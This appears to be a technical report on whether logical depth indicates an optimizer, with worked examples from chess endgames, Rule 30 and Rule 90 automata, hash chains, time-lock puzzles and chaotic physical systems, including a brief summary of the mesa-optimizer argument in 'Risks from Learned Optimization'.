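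Whether the chess tables are deep depends on the time scale. *Estimating Total Search Space Size for Specific Piece Sets in Chess* (2018) puts their size at over 500 trillion positions. To compute them in six months, the supercomputer had to process about 30 million positions per second. Each position takes only a moderate amount of work, and the total is huge mainly because there are so many positions. Computing the tables takes much longer than printing them, but perhaps only by a factor of thousands or millions, so they are shallow on a scale that ignores polynomial differences.

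A single perfectly played game is shorter but might be deeper relative to its length. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) mentions a seven-piece position in which the winning side needs 545 moves to force checkmate against the best defense. With the replies, the game has about 1,089 moves, or about 13,000 bits at twelve bits per move. One can describe the game by giving the rules, the starting position, the backward procedure and a way to break ties between equally good moves.

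Computing the game from this description requires a table for the starting pieces and one for every set of pieces that captures and promotions could lead to. A single table can be very large, since a king and four knights against a king and queen, for instance, can be arranged on the board in about 130 billion ways. The gap between filling in billions of positions and printing the resulting 13,000 bits is much larger than the gap between computing a whole table and printing it.

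The evidence in such a game is still limited. A fast program could store each move as its place in the list of legal moves. With about thirty legal moves, that takes five bits per move, or about 5,400 bits for the game. The significance can't be much more than this, and the instructions for the backward procedure reduce it further. There might also be a shortcut, such as a simple rule that gives the same moves quickly. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that correct play in endgames can look artificial and counter-intuitive. That makes a simple rule seem unlikely but, as with the digits of pi, does not exclude one.

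### Search as a compressed policy

A closely related idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Training is an optimizer, because it adjusts a neural network until the network scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when the trained network will itself search for good outputs by some criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer.

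One reason to expect mesa-optimizers is that a search procedure can be much shorter than the policy it produces. For example, a network might have to output a path through a long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, but a general method for finding paths takes few. Training that favors short descriptions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one.

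They also give a simple model of how training divides the work. Suppose the environment has N different situations, each needing its own policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the range of remaining options. Building a network that performs x bits of search for itself costs training f(x) bits, and training spreads what is left evenly over the situations. Each situation then receives

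(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 50x. Training could spend everything on a network that searches, which gives x = 20, or spend nothing on it, which gives x = 0. With 10 situations, the network without search receives 100 bits per situation and the searching one only 20. With 100 situations, the network without search receives 10 bits and the searching one still has 20. More varied environments favor search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable assumptions.

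Search can have a short description, but it takes time whenever the system runs, while a policy worked out in advance can respond immediately. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore predicts that training that penalizes long descriptions will favor mesa-optimizers, and that training that penalizes long running times will work against them. Logical depth measures this trade-off between description length and running time, but a policy with a short, slow encoding need not be deep, because an equally short program may produce it quickly. For example, a maze-solver that keeps track of where it has been needs to visit each square only once, so it can find a path through a million squares in a few million steps, which makes the path shallow given the maze.

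Hubinger and colleagues also use a narrower definition of an optimizer than the working definition in this report. They require an optimizer to search internally, using an objective that it represents explicitly, so whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behavior. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does no searching. The designer, who searched by comparing possible caps, is an optimizer under either definition, but the cap is not.

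### Optimizers with shallow behavior

The bottle cap is initial evidence against the necessity claim, that every optimizer's behavior is deep. Many goals are easy. Hubinger and colleagues note that a few simple rules give perfect play in tic-tac-toe. A program that examines every continuation before each move is an optimizer, but it may play exactly the moves those rules give. Chess has easy goals too. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* studies a strategy for a king and rook against a lone king, an ending with 399,112 legal positions, in which the stronger side keeps shrinking the rectangle available to the enemy king. A program can quickly choose moves from such rules, so the policy is shallow.

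A hard search can also lead to monotonous behavior. Suppose a controller simulates thousands of ways to adjust a valve every minute and always chooses to keep it shut. After two years, its record is about a million zeros, which a trivial program can print. The physical result of a search can be just as shallow. A robot may carefully plan every stroke of a sanding belt, but if it succeeds, the board is evenly smooth.

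Some results are too short to be deep. *Pentago is a First Player Win* describes a backward analysis of the board game pentago that covered 3 × 10^15 states. The answer takes one bit, and a program that prints this bit without any analysis is about as short as a program can be.

A wasteful search can also produce a shallow result, because depth depends on the work needed to produce the result, not on how much work a particular optimizer did. Shuffling twenty numbered cards until they happen to be in order takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average. This process counts as an optimizer because it selects by a criterion, but a program that counts to twenty gives the same result. If somebody searched for years and found the 20×16 coloring that Fenner and colleagues' formula produces, the search would not make the coloring any deeper.

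Efficient optimizers can also produce shallow behavior. A route planner may find the shortest way across a city in a fraction of a second. If its inputs are shallow, the slow growth law makes a deep result very unlikely from such a short computation. A better algorithm for the same task can therefore only lower the upper limit on the depth of its results, even though it makes the optimizer more capable.

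### Hard problems that arrive from outside

Even when a search is both necessary and slow, the record may be shallow, because a program that repeats the search must also include the problem being solved. For example, suppose a university timetable satisfies the course choices of 2,000 students. The timetable alone may have no short description, since describing it as the best solution requires listing those choices. If the choices take more bits than the timetable, a program that prints the timetable directly is shorter.

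Recording the choices along with the timetable doesn't always make the record deep. Suppose a machine receives a long series of numbers, each the product of two large primes, and returns the primes. No fast method for ordinary computers is publicly known, so the machine has to search. But anyone could quickly produce the same kind of record by choosing primes at random and multiplying them, so the record is shallow even though the machine took a long time to find the answers.

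The computation shows up only in relative depth, which treats the problems as given. A program that receives the products can either search for the primes or contain them verbatim. The search program is much shorter but, as far as anyone knows, slow, so the answers are probably deep relative to the problems. To detect this machine, an observer has to know its inputs and exclude them from its behavior. The empty 17×17 grid and the rules of chess don't raise this difficulty, because those problems take few bits to state.

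### Which optimizers depth can detect

An optimizer produces detectably deep behavior when it solves a problem that every method with a comparably short description solves slowly. The problem must also be short to state, or the observer must have it as an input. The record of the behavior must be long, and most of it must follow from the optimizer's criterion rather than from arbitrary choices among equally good results. A perfectly played endgame of 545 moves may meet these conditions. A thermostat, a route planner and a tic-tac-toe program do not, although all three may choose well.

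Depth also can't show which system did the searching. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) points out that endgame tables play perfectly and effortlessly, by looking up each move. A program could instead repeat the whole backward analysis before every move. If it breaks ties the same way as the table, the two play identical games, with identical depth. Only the program that repeats the analysis is an optimizer under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. The depth of the table's play comes from a computation finished before the game began, so depth can be evidence of past computation even when the observed system does no searching.

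Shallow behavior is weak evidence against an optimizer. If one optimizer in a hundred produced deep behavior, 99% would produce shallow behavior, so a shallow record could lower the odds of an optimizer by at most 1%. Deep behavior could still be strong evidence for one. If one in ten thousand other processes produced deep behavior, a deep record would multiply the odds of an optimizer by a hundred.

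## Deep outputs without goals: cellular automata and iterated functions

Depth is weaker evidence of an optimizer if processes with no criterion for comparing alternatives also often produce deep results. The simplest candidates apply one fixed rule repeatedly. A cellular automaton applies its rule to every cell of a row or grid at once, and an iterated function takes each output as its next input. Neither compares alternatives, but both can be described in a few lines and run for a very long time.

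### Rule 30 by hand

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own current value and those of its left and right neighbors. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. The number of a rule is its eight outputs read as a binary number. Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary:

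| Left, center, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New center | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Stephen Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), condenses the table into a formula: the new value is left XOR (center OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Starting from a single 1 with 0s on both sides, the first rows are:

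```
row 0         1
row 1        111
row 2       11001
row 3      1101111
row 4     110010001
row 5    11011110111
```

For example, the three middle cells of row 1 are 1, 1, 1, so the table gives 0 for the center of row 2. The center column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 from the top.

Row k has 2k + 1 cells, so reaching row N takes 3 + 5 + … + (2N + 1) = N² + 2N cell updates, or about a trillion for row 1,000,000. The description of that row consists of the eight-entry table, the starting cell and the 20-bit number N, and is hardly longer than the description of a million zeros.

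### How deep the center column could be

Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, writes that the center column of a cellular automaton "seems to be a logically deep sequence". His picture shows Rule 86, which is Rule 30 with left and right exchanged. The two rules produce mirror-image patterns from a single starting cell, so their center columns are the same. He argues that the column has a very short description, that long simulations find no statistical regularity in it, and that people believe direct simulation is the only way to obtain it. Simulating N steps takes a number of operations proportional to N².

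These facts set an upper limit on the depth. Bennett explains that if a computer can simulate a known cause in t steps, the slow growth law makes an effect much deeper than t unlikely. A lower limit is harder to prove, because one must show that no equally simple cause produces the same effect faster. For the first million center cells of Rule 30, the upper limit is about a trillion steps. Printing those cells takes about a million steps, so even at the upper limit the column would be shallow on a scale that ignores polynomial differences.

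Starting the recording later raises the limit on how deep the cells can be. A million center cells beginning at row 2^1,000,000 still have a tiny description, because the row number is short to write down, but stepping to that row takes about 2^2,000,000 updates. If stepping were the only way to get there, these cells would be deep even on the coarse scale. No physical machine could perform that many updates, but a million cells beginning at row one billion would still take about 10^18 updates to reach.

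### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under Rule 90, each new cell is the XOR of its left and right neighbors, and its own value doesn't matter. A single 1 gives these rows:

```
row 0        1
row 1       101
row 2      10001
row 3     1010101
row 4    100000001
```

Over many rows, this builds an intricate-looking pattern of triangles nested inside triangles. Computing row N step by step takes about N² cell updates, as it does for Rule 30.

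But Pascal's triangle gives a much faster way to compute the pattern. Each cell is the sum of the two diagonally above it, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Pascal's triangle follows the same rule with ordinary addition, so Rule 90 produces Pascal's triangle with 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even one, separated by 0s. The kth entry of row n, counting from 0, is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in n. For example, in row 5 (binary 101), entry 4 (100) is 5, which is odd, and entry 2 (010) is 10, which is even. Checking one cell this way takes about log n steps, and computing a whole row takes little longer than printing it.

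The shortcut works from any starting row. Two steps of Rule 90 replace each cell with the XOR of the cells two places to its left and right, and in general 2^k steps use the cells 2^k places away. A program can jump a million steps in seven passes because 1,000,000 is the sum of seven powers of two. The jumps work because XOR lets us compute the effect of each starting cell separately and then combine the results.

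Rule 150, which takes the XOR of all three cells, has a similar shortcut. Its center column is all 1s. In the column next to it, the nth cell depends only on whether the binary form of n ends in an even or an odd number of zeros. Wolfram points out that Rule 150 differs only slightly from Rule 30. If the three cells are p, q and r, Rule 150 computes p + q + r modulo 2, and Rule 30 computes p + q + r + qr modulo 2. The extra product prevents the effects of different starting cells from simply adding up.

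The lack of such a structure doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, and an irregular appearance is a poor guide to whether one does. Wolfram's example is the powers of 3 written in base 6, one below another. A cellular automaton generates this complicated-looking pattern exactly, but the nth power takes only about log n multiplications if you square repeatedly (3, 9, 81, 6,561 and so on) instead of multiplying by 3 each time.

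### Whether Rule 30 has a shortcut

Wolfram offered $30,000 in 2019 for answers to three questions about Rule 30's center column. One is whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. He strongly suspects that it does, but notes that almost all known lower bounds of this kind are weak. Many come only from the fact that a program needs about log n steps to read n.

The question was still open in 2026. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) finds a shortcut for counting certain features of Rule 22, a symmetric relative, but leaves open whether a similar shortcut works for Rule 30.

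*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes some simple shortcuts, though it does not settle the question either. It considers machines that have a fixed number of internal states, read the binary digits of n from last to first, and output the nth cell. For the column beside the center of Rule 150, four states are enough, because the machine only has to track whether it has seen an even or odd number of zeros before the first 1. For Rule 30's center column, the first 131,072 cells show that any such machine needs at least 8,191 states. The result doesn't apply to programs with growing memory, so a short program that uses some unknown formula could still exist.

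Statistical evidence is even less informative about depth. Wolfram counts 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros among the first billion cells of the center column. He also ran many randomness tests and tried to train a neural network to predict the column, but found no regularity. The digits of pi pass such tests too, and so would the output of a good cipher, even though that output is shallow.

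Random-looking behavior can also stop abruptly. Wolfram shows an automaton with four colors whose center column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same color for at least a million. If Rule 30's column ever began to repeat, everything after that point would be shallow, because a program could store one period and repeat it instead of running the simulation. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles on a single value, but does not rule out longer repeating patterns.

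Even a proof of Wolfram's conjecture would not show that the first million cells are deep. A program might work down the column with a fixed amount of work per cell. It would take about n steps to reach the nth cell, as the conjecture requires, but would produce all million cells about as fast as printing them. A proof would come closer for the cells starting at row 2^1,000,000, since 2^1,000,000 steps is far more than printing takes. It would still have to cover programs that contain stored hints about those cells, because the definition of logical depth allows them.

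### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its nth state with much less work than running the process. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, try to make this idea exact. They reject the literal requirement that a program pass through every earlier state, because a program could avoid doing so without taking a shortcut, by computing slightly altered versions of all the states and correcting only the last one.

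Their definition allows for such detours. A process is irreducible if every program that can compute the nth state for any given n also produces, in order, data from which one can quickly recover each earlier state. "Quickly" means in much less time than an average step of the fastest simulation takes. They prove that no program can beat the fastest step-by-step simulation of such a process by more than a constant factor.

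Zwirn and Delahaye first tried to define irreducibility through logical depth, by requiring the depth of an automaton's nth row to grow like n². They gave this up because some processes produce a single bit at each step, and a single bit is never deep, even if finding it requires running the whole process. Depth also allows a different program for each row, whereas irreducibility is about one program that works for all of them.

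A process can thus be irreducible without having deep states, or have deep states without being irreducible. If simulating a process takes n³ steps and the best shortcut takes n², the process is reducible, but its states may still be deep because n² steps may be far more than printing them requires.

Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, the nth prime number and the decimal digits of 2^n as candidates for irreducibility, but they do not prove that any particular process is irreducible. The digits of 2^n appear to fail the test, because repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method produces them in far fewer steps than n doublings. Since one candidate appears to have a known shortcut, we should be only moderately confident that Rule 30 has none.

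### Capable systems and deep states

Some automata are computationally universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that a computer can. Matthew Cook proved this for Rule 110, whose starting row can serve as a program. Bennett distinguishes universality, a property of a system, from depth, which describes a particular state. A universal system can produce complex behavior but may never have done so.

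One of his examples is a single particle bouncing inside a box with a suitably complicated shape. One can choose a starting condition from which the particle enters a marked region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. The box is universal before anyone releases the particle, but no computation has taken place. Rule 110 is also universal, but a row of zeros under it stays a row of zeros forever.

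Universal systems often do little when they run. Grassberger reports that in the Game of Life, which is universal, patterns from a random start usually seem to grow more complex for about 400 steps and send out gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid. The gliders then collide with the interesting structures and destroy them, and after about 2,000 steps only dull ones remain.

Conversely, depth doesn't require a universal system. Nobody knows whether Rule 30 is universal, and Wolfram notes that a proof would only show that it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. The proof would not imply anything about the row with a single 1.

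For an example of a system that becomes deep as it runs, Bennett uses a reversible automaton in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*. It is a single row of cells, and its rule uses both the present row and the one before it:

1. Look at the four nearest neighbors of a cell in the present row, two on each side.
2. If exactly two of them are black, the cell's next color is the opposite of its previous color.
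3. Otherwise, its next color is the same as its previous color.

If a cell was white one step ago and its neighbors are now black, white, white and black, it will be black next, whatever its present color. The automaton is reversible because applying the same rule with the next and previous rows swapped recovers the past.

Bennett starts the automaton from a repeating pattern with one defect. A disturbance spreads from the defect like the wake of a boat, becoming larger and more complex as it goes. He says the disturbance's depth increases steadily at first because it reflects how long the automaton has run, although the automaton would lose this depth after an astronomically long time. No step chooses a better pattern over a worse one. Here too, the depth is plausible but unproven, as Bennett concedes that nobody can exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in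 the memory it uses.

### Hashing a trillion times

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, often 256 bits. Designers try to make the output look unrelated to the input. Suppose a computer hashes the number 0, then hashes the result, and repeats this for a trillion hashes in all. A description of the last output needs only the code for the hash function, the starting value and the number of repetitions, and that number fits in 40 bits. For a well-designed function, nobody has published a way to reach the last output without computing the ones before it.

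The last output by itself still can't have much depth, because it is only 256 bits long and a program that prints it directly may well be shorter than one that contains the hash function.

Recording the last ten thousand outputs gives 2.56 million bits, but the record still cannot be deep with more than about 256 bits of significance. A program can store the first of these outputs and compute the rest with 9,999 hashes, and this program is at most about 256 bits longer than the one that starts from 0.

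Keeping every billionth output works much better, and gives a thousand outputs, or 256,000 bits. To skip a billion hashes, a program has to store the output at the end of the gap, which takes 256 bits. To halve its running time, it has to store about 500 outputs, or 128,000 bits. If there is no shortcut, this record is about half a trillion hashes deep at a significance level of roughly 128,000 bits.

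The difference matters for any process with a small memory. A program can store the memory's contents at the start of the recording and continue from there, so the significance of any depth added by earlier history is at most the memory's size in bits. Only a recording that spans the history can provide stronger evidence of it. Rule 30 largely avoids this limit because its rows keep growing, and storing a late row takes more bits than storing the center column up to that row.

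A hash chain involves no selection, because no output counts as better than another. Bitcoin miners do use a hash function to search, trying inputs until one gives an output below a target number. If a miner succeeds after a trillion attempts, a program can specify the winning attempt in about 40 bits and skip the others. The miner's result therefore has at most about 40 bits of significance, far less than the spaced record of a hash chain that uses as many hashes.

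### Squaring with a hidden shortcut

A time-lock puzzle also repeats a simple operation many times, but the person who sets it has a shortcut. The setter picks two large primes and publishes their product, n. The solver starts with 2, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by n, then does the same to each result, for t squarings in total. The answer is the remainder when 2^(2^t) is divided by n. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest used this design for the LCS35 puzzle, which he intended to take years of computing to solve.

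Anyone who knows p and q can finish almost at once by replacing the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). This works because, when successive powers of 2 are divided by n, the remainders repeat with a period that divides (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 7 and q = 11, for example, n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. Squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The shortcut is to divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then compute 2^4 = 16. For a 2,048-bit n and a trillion squarings, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications at most.

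A record containing n and the answer is shallow, even if the person who produced it spent years squaring. The obvious program for generating the record stores n and performs a trillion squarings. But a program that is only slightly longer can store p and q, which take about 1,024 bits each, multiply them to get n, and finish in well under a second. The answer alone is shallow too, because it is no longer than n and a program can print it directly.

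If the observer receives n separately, the answer may still be deep relative to n. The slow program then needs only a few instructions, while the fast one has to store p, which takes up to about 1,000 bits. If n came from the first 2,048 binary digits of pi, a short program could compute it, but a fast program for the factors might have to store them, which would take many more bits. The answers could then be deep even without a separate copy of n, provided that n is hard to factor.

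The time-lock puzzle weakens any argument that a long chain must be deep because no outsider can shorten it. The puzzle's setter had a shortcut from the start, and including it barely lengthens the description.

### Refuting sufficiency

The sufficiency claim, that everything deep came from an optimizer, is false if Rule 30 or a hash chain has no shortcut. But both examples depend on unproven assumptions, so a defender could say that every object known for certain to be deep came from a search.

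The procedure that produces the provably deep 10,000-bit string selects among candidate strings by a criterion, so it counts as an optimizer under the working definition. The string therefore does not answer this objection, even though its depth needs no assumptions.

The halting sequence is a cleaner counterexample. The program that computes it runs Turing machines side by side and records which ones stop, without selecting for any outcome. Bennett proved without any unproven conjecture that the sequence is deep, which implies that for any computable time limit, all sufficiently long initial stretches are deeper than that limit. Depth therefore does not always imply an optimizer. However, no physical process could carry out this computation, and some of the machines would themselves perform searches.

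For processes that could exist, the assumptions remain, including one about systems with limited memory. A system with n bits of memory can pass through at most 2^n states before it repeats, and some systems seem to use a large part of this range. Wolfram joined the ends of Rule 30's row to form a ring of n cells and found that, for the small rings he tested, the pattern repeats after about 2^(0.63n) steps. Running such a ring for exponentially many steps might seem to produce an exponentially deep state.

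That would be impossible if P = PSPACE, that is, if every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory were also solvable in a polynomial amount of time. A program could then predict, in time polynomial in n, the state of any such ring after any number of steps. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Many theorists also believe that strong pseudorandom generators exist, which turn a short seed into a long output that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Bennett points out that if these generators exist, computers with limited memory can produce exponentially deep outputs, and so can physical systems that behave like them. Goal-free processes of a realistic size could then produce deep outputs, although Rule 30 or any particular hash function might not be an example, since each might still have a shortcut.

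The more common these cases are, the more they weaken depth as evidence of an optimizer. Wolfram says that behavior as complex as Rule 30's is common among simple programs, and he suspects that irreducibility is too. If he is right, and if such programs also output long records of their computation, deep outputs produced without an optimizer would be far from rare.

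## Chaotic physics: when depth builds up and when it disappears

A physical system is chaotic when tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially, until the two histories no longer resemble each other. Weather and colliding gas molecules are chaotic, but they don't compare alternatives by any criterion. If chaos alone made their states deep, there would be deep objects everywhere that no optimizer produced.

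### The doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. Mathematicians write this as x → 2x mod 1 and call it the doubling map or Bernoulli shift. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point disappears:

0.1011001… → 0.011001… → 0.11001… → 0.1001…

Suppose an observer writes 1 whenever x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. Each entry is the first binary digit of x after the point, so the record (1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) lists the binary digits of the starting number.

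Two starting numbers that agree in their first 50 digits produce records that match for 50 steps and may then differ completely. An observer who measured the start to 50 digits can't predict step 51, but the digit recorded at that step was already in the starting number, so the map didn't create it. The digits of a typical starting number look like coin tosses, so the record is shallow however long the map runs.

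The record can inherit structure from the starting number. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) uses the binary digits of √2 as an example of a series that looks random but has a simple description. Starting from √2 − 1, the map reads out those digits. If the starting digits contained a provably deep string, the record would be deep too, but only because the starting digits were already deep.

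Other chaotic maps require more arithmetic. According to *A Smoothed Analysis of the Space Complexity of Computing a Chaotic Sequence* (2024), theorists have done little work on how hard it is to compute the sequences these maps produce. In *Sampling Chaotic Trajectories Quickly in Parallel*, the physicist Machta studied one case, the quadratic map x → rx(1 − x), with a little random noise at each step. For r = 3.7, an error of one ten-millionth grows to full size in about 45 steps. Because the starting value soon stops mattering, many processors can each start from an unrelated random number and compute a short segment of 228 steps. They then adjust the values until neighboring segments join up to within the allowed noise. In Machta's numerical tests, the number of parallel steps grew only like the logarithm of the trajectory's length, though he says that firm conclusions about the scaling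 need more work.

In his view, the result makes precise the intuition that chaotic systems do not generate complex histories. Even without parallel processors, these trajectories are shallow on a coarse time scale. Computing a trajectory of a million values takes about a million applications of the map, and printing it also takes time proportional to its length.

### A thousand cells with a simple start

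Depth can build up in a closed deterministic system that starts simply, if someone records its exact state. Bennett's reversible automaton is one example. A similar system might have 1,000 binary cells, with a rule and starting pattern that together take 200 bits to program.

One program can print the state at step 1,000,000 by listing all 1,000 cells, which takes 1,000 bits. Another can compute the state from the rule and starting pattern, which take 200 bits, and the step number, which takes 20. The second program is 780 bits shorter but has to perform a billion cell updates. If there is no shortcut, the state is about a billion computational steps deep, with somewhat less than 780 bits of significance.

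Later steps have longer numbers:

| Step | Bits to name the step | Bits for the whole history | Bits saved over listing the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 220 | 780 |
| a trillion | 40 | 240 | 760 |
| typical step near 2^500 | 500 | 700 | 300 |
| typical step near 2^800 | 800 | 1,000 | 0 |
| typical step near 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | none |

In *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, Bennett (2018) explains why depth rises and then falls. At first, the running time grows with the step number, while the number of bits needed to name the step grows only with the logarithm of that number. Near the end, naming the step takes about as many bits as the state itself, so the true history is no more plausible than a print program, and the state is shallow.

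The word "typical" matters because the state at exactly step 2^1,000 could still be deep, since 2^1,000 is a short expression. Few step numbers can be written so briefly. A counting argument leads to the same conclusion. If the system passes through most of its 2^1,000 possible states, most of the states it visits have no short description of any kind.

This decline is extremely slow. A machine that had run a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would now be at about step 2^88. Describing its 1,000 cells by their history would still take over 700 fewer bits than listing their values.

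The state may look random long before that. The Wolfram Institute's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* points out that you can always recompute such an output from the rule and the initial state, even though no known method finds regularities in the output alone. The state would then be cryptic as well as deep.

Real systems are rarely closed, and outside disturbances can remove depth much faster than the growing step number does. Suppose a disturbance occasionally flips one of the thousand cells. A program that retraces the history must include the time and place of each flip, and specifying one of a billion cell updates takes 30 bits. About thirty unpredictable flips use up the 780-bit advantage. This assumes that every flip leaves a trace in the final state, as it does in a reversible system. A system that corrected its errors could stay deep for longer.

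### Equilibrium and the Gibbs phase rule

A system is at equilibrium when its statistical properties have stopped changing. Bennett argues that systems at equilibrium usually cannot correct errors or store information reliably. His argument uses a generalized form of the Gibbs phase rule from thermodynamics. Under this rule, a system whose parts interact only with their neighbors has just one stable phase at almost every choice of temperature, pressure and interaction strength.

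At ordinary pressure, water is ice at −5 °C and liquid at 5 °C, and both phases are stable together only at 0 °C. Someone who wanted to store a bit as "ice" or "liquid" would have to hold the temperature at exactly 0 °C. If the temperature drifted, a patch of the more stable phase would form, spread, and erase the bit.

A system that forgets its starting state can't be programmed by setting that state, so it can't be computationally universal. You can also imitate its current state by choosing at random among the states typical of its phase, however long the system has been running. Depth can therefore fall. When asked about a flask of dead bacteria, Bennett said it was probably still deep just after they died, but would be shallow again once they had decayed to an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on.

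This seems to conflict with the thousand cells, whose depth lasts for an astronomical time, but the two cases differ in what the observer records and whether the system is closed. If a perfectly closed gas started in a simple state, a record of every molecule's exact position and velocity could be deep long after the gas looked uniform. Outside disturbances soon remove that depth, and a record of only temperature and pressure never has it.

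The phase rule does not apply to dissipative systems, which outside conditions keep from reaching equilibrium. Bennett gives the example of a family of cellular automata by Andrei Toom. In the best-known one, each cell on a grid takes the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbors. A patch of wrong values then shrinks from one corner until it vanishes, even if noise slightly favors the wrong value. Peter Gács constructed a one-dimensional automaton that can carry out any computation despite noise in every cell.

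So dissipation makes lasting depth possible but doesn't guarantee it. In an earlier chapter, *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, Bennett writes that the supposed link between dissipation and self-organization had remained informal, largely because nobody had an adequate mathematical definition of organization. He also leaves open whether quantum entanglement lets some systems keep a memory at equilibrium.

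### Sun and earth

The sun is far from equilibrium but seems to retain little information about its past. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* notes that the sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium indicates its age, but that its hot, turbulent gas probably soon wipes out details such as the positions of old sunspots. The solid earth preserves far more of its past, so its depth can keep growing as long as it stays out of equilibrium.

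The comparison between the sun and the biosphere depends on how one counts computation. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta makes a deliberately crude estimate of total work by multiplying mass by the time needed to reach a realistic present state. He uses 10^30 kilograms and a million years for the sun, and 10^20 kilograms and a billion years for the biosphere. The sun's total work is then ten million times the biosphere's, although the biosphere needs a thousand times as long.

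Machta prefers to measure depth in time, and defines physical depth as the average number of parallel steps that the best algorithm needs to produce a typical state of a system from random bits. The number of processors may grow as any fixed power of the system's size, and sending data between them adds no steps. A bigger sample of the same gas is therefore hardly any deeper, because more processors handle the extra molecules. The depth of two independent systems together is the larger of their two depths, so the sun's size doesn't mask the depth of the biosphere.

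Bennett's depth, by contrast, is a property of a single state and usually counts every operation. A large but monotonous object can therefore have a large absolute depth just because it takes long to print. Comparing depth with printing time removes most of this effect. Machta estimates that each kilogram of the biosphere requires a thousand times as much simulated history as each kilogram of the sun.

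Machta also assigns no depth to pseudorandom states, because truly random bits are a good enough substitute for them. Under Bennett's definition, the same states can be deep if the short programs that produce them take a long time to run. The thousand cells at step 1,000,000 might therefore be deep by Bennett's definition but not Machta's.

### Turbulence and the growth of clusters

Bennett asked whether turbulence can generate depth even though it doesn't explicitly compute, copy genes or correct errors. His example was Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries. He wondered whether it contains evidence of its particular history, or whether today's spot is objectively no different from the spot of a century ago. If the spot keeps losing the traces of its past, as the sun's surface seems to, its age adds nothing to its depth.

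Machta's work answers similar questions for simpler physical models, though it doesn't settle this one. Several processes that appear to need a long history can be simulated in far fewer steps by working in parallel. In invasion percolation, a model of water pushing oil through porous rock, a cluster grows one site at a time, always at the site on its edge with the lowest resistance. A parallel algorithm produces the same clusters in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of their size.

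In *Parallel dynamics and computational complexity of the Bak-Sneppen model*, Machta and Li found a similar shortcut for a toy model of evolution. At each step, the least fit species and its neighbors receive new random fitness values. A parallel computer can generate a history of the model in exponentially fewer steps than the history contains. This surprised them because events far apart in the model are correlated, which seemed to imply that each step depended on the ones before. Since the model selects the least fit species at every step, the result also shows that even a long series of selections need not produce much depth.

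Diffusion-limited aggregation appears to be deeper. A particle wanders at random until it touches a cluster and sticks, and then the next particle starts. The outer tips catch most of the new particles, so early chance events determine where the main branches will be. Machta reports that this process can encode the evaluation of any logic circuit, which makes a very fast parallel method unlikely. In the algorithm he describes, the number of steps grows roughly as N^0.58 for N particles in two dimensions, so a cluster with a hundred times as many particles needs about 14 times as many steps.

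If the particles start at the center instead, and stick as soon as they step outside the cluster, the result is nearly a disk. Bumps soon even out, so early random differences have little effect on the final shape. A parallel algorithm needs about 10 steps for 10,000 particles and 13 for 40,000.

Diffusion-limited aggregation is therefore a good candidate for a physical process that gains depth without selecting anything. Its depth is modest, though, because one processor can simulate the growth in polynomial time, which makes the clusters shallow on a scale that ignores polynomial differences. The circuit result also concerns specially arranged particle paths, so a typical cluster might be easier to produce.

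### Moore's particle

Even one chaotic particle can carry out a long computation if its starting state is chosen carefully. The physicist Cristopher Moore showed this in 1990 for a particle moving in a suitably shaped box. Each time the particle crosses a certain plane, its position gives two numbers, whose binary digits can represent a Turing machine's tape on either side of the head. Doubling one number and halving the other moves a digit between them, which is equivalent to moving the head by one cell. The shape of the box produces this shift and also changes the digits next to the head according to the machine's rules.

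This is how the path of the particle in Bennett's earlier example can reveal whether White has a winning strategy in chess. The particle's starting position encodes a program that analyzes the game. Bennett says that from a different starting position, the particle enters a marked region only if the millionth decimal digit of pi is 7.

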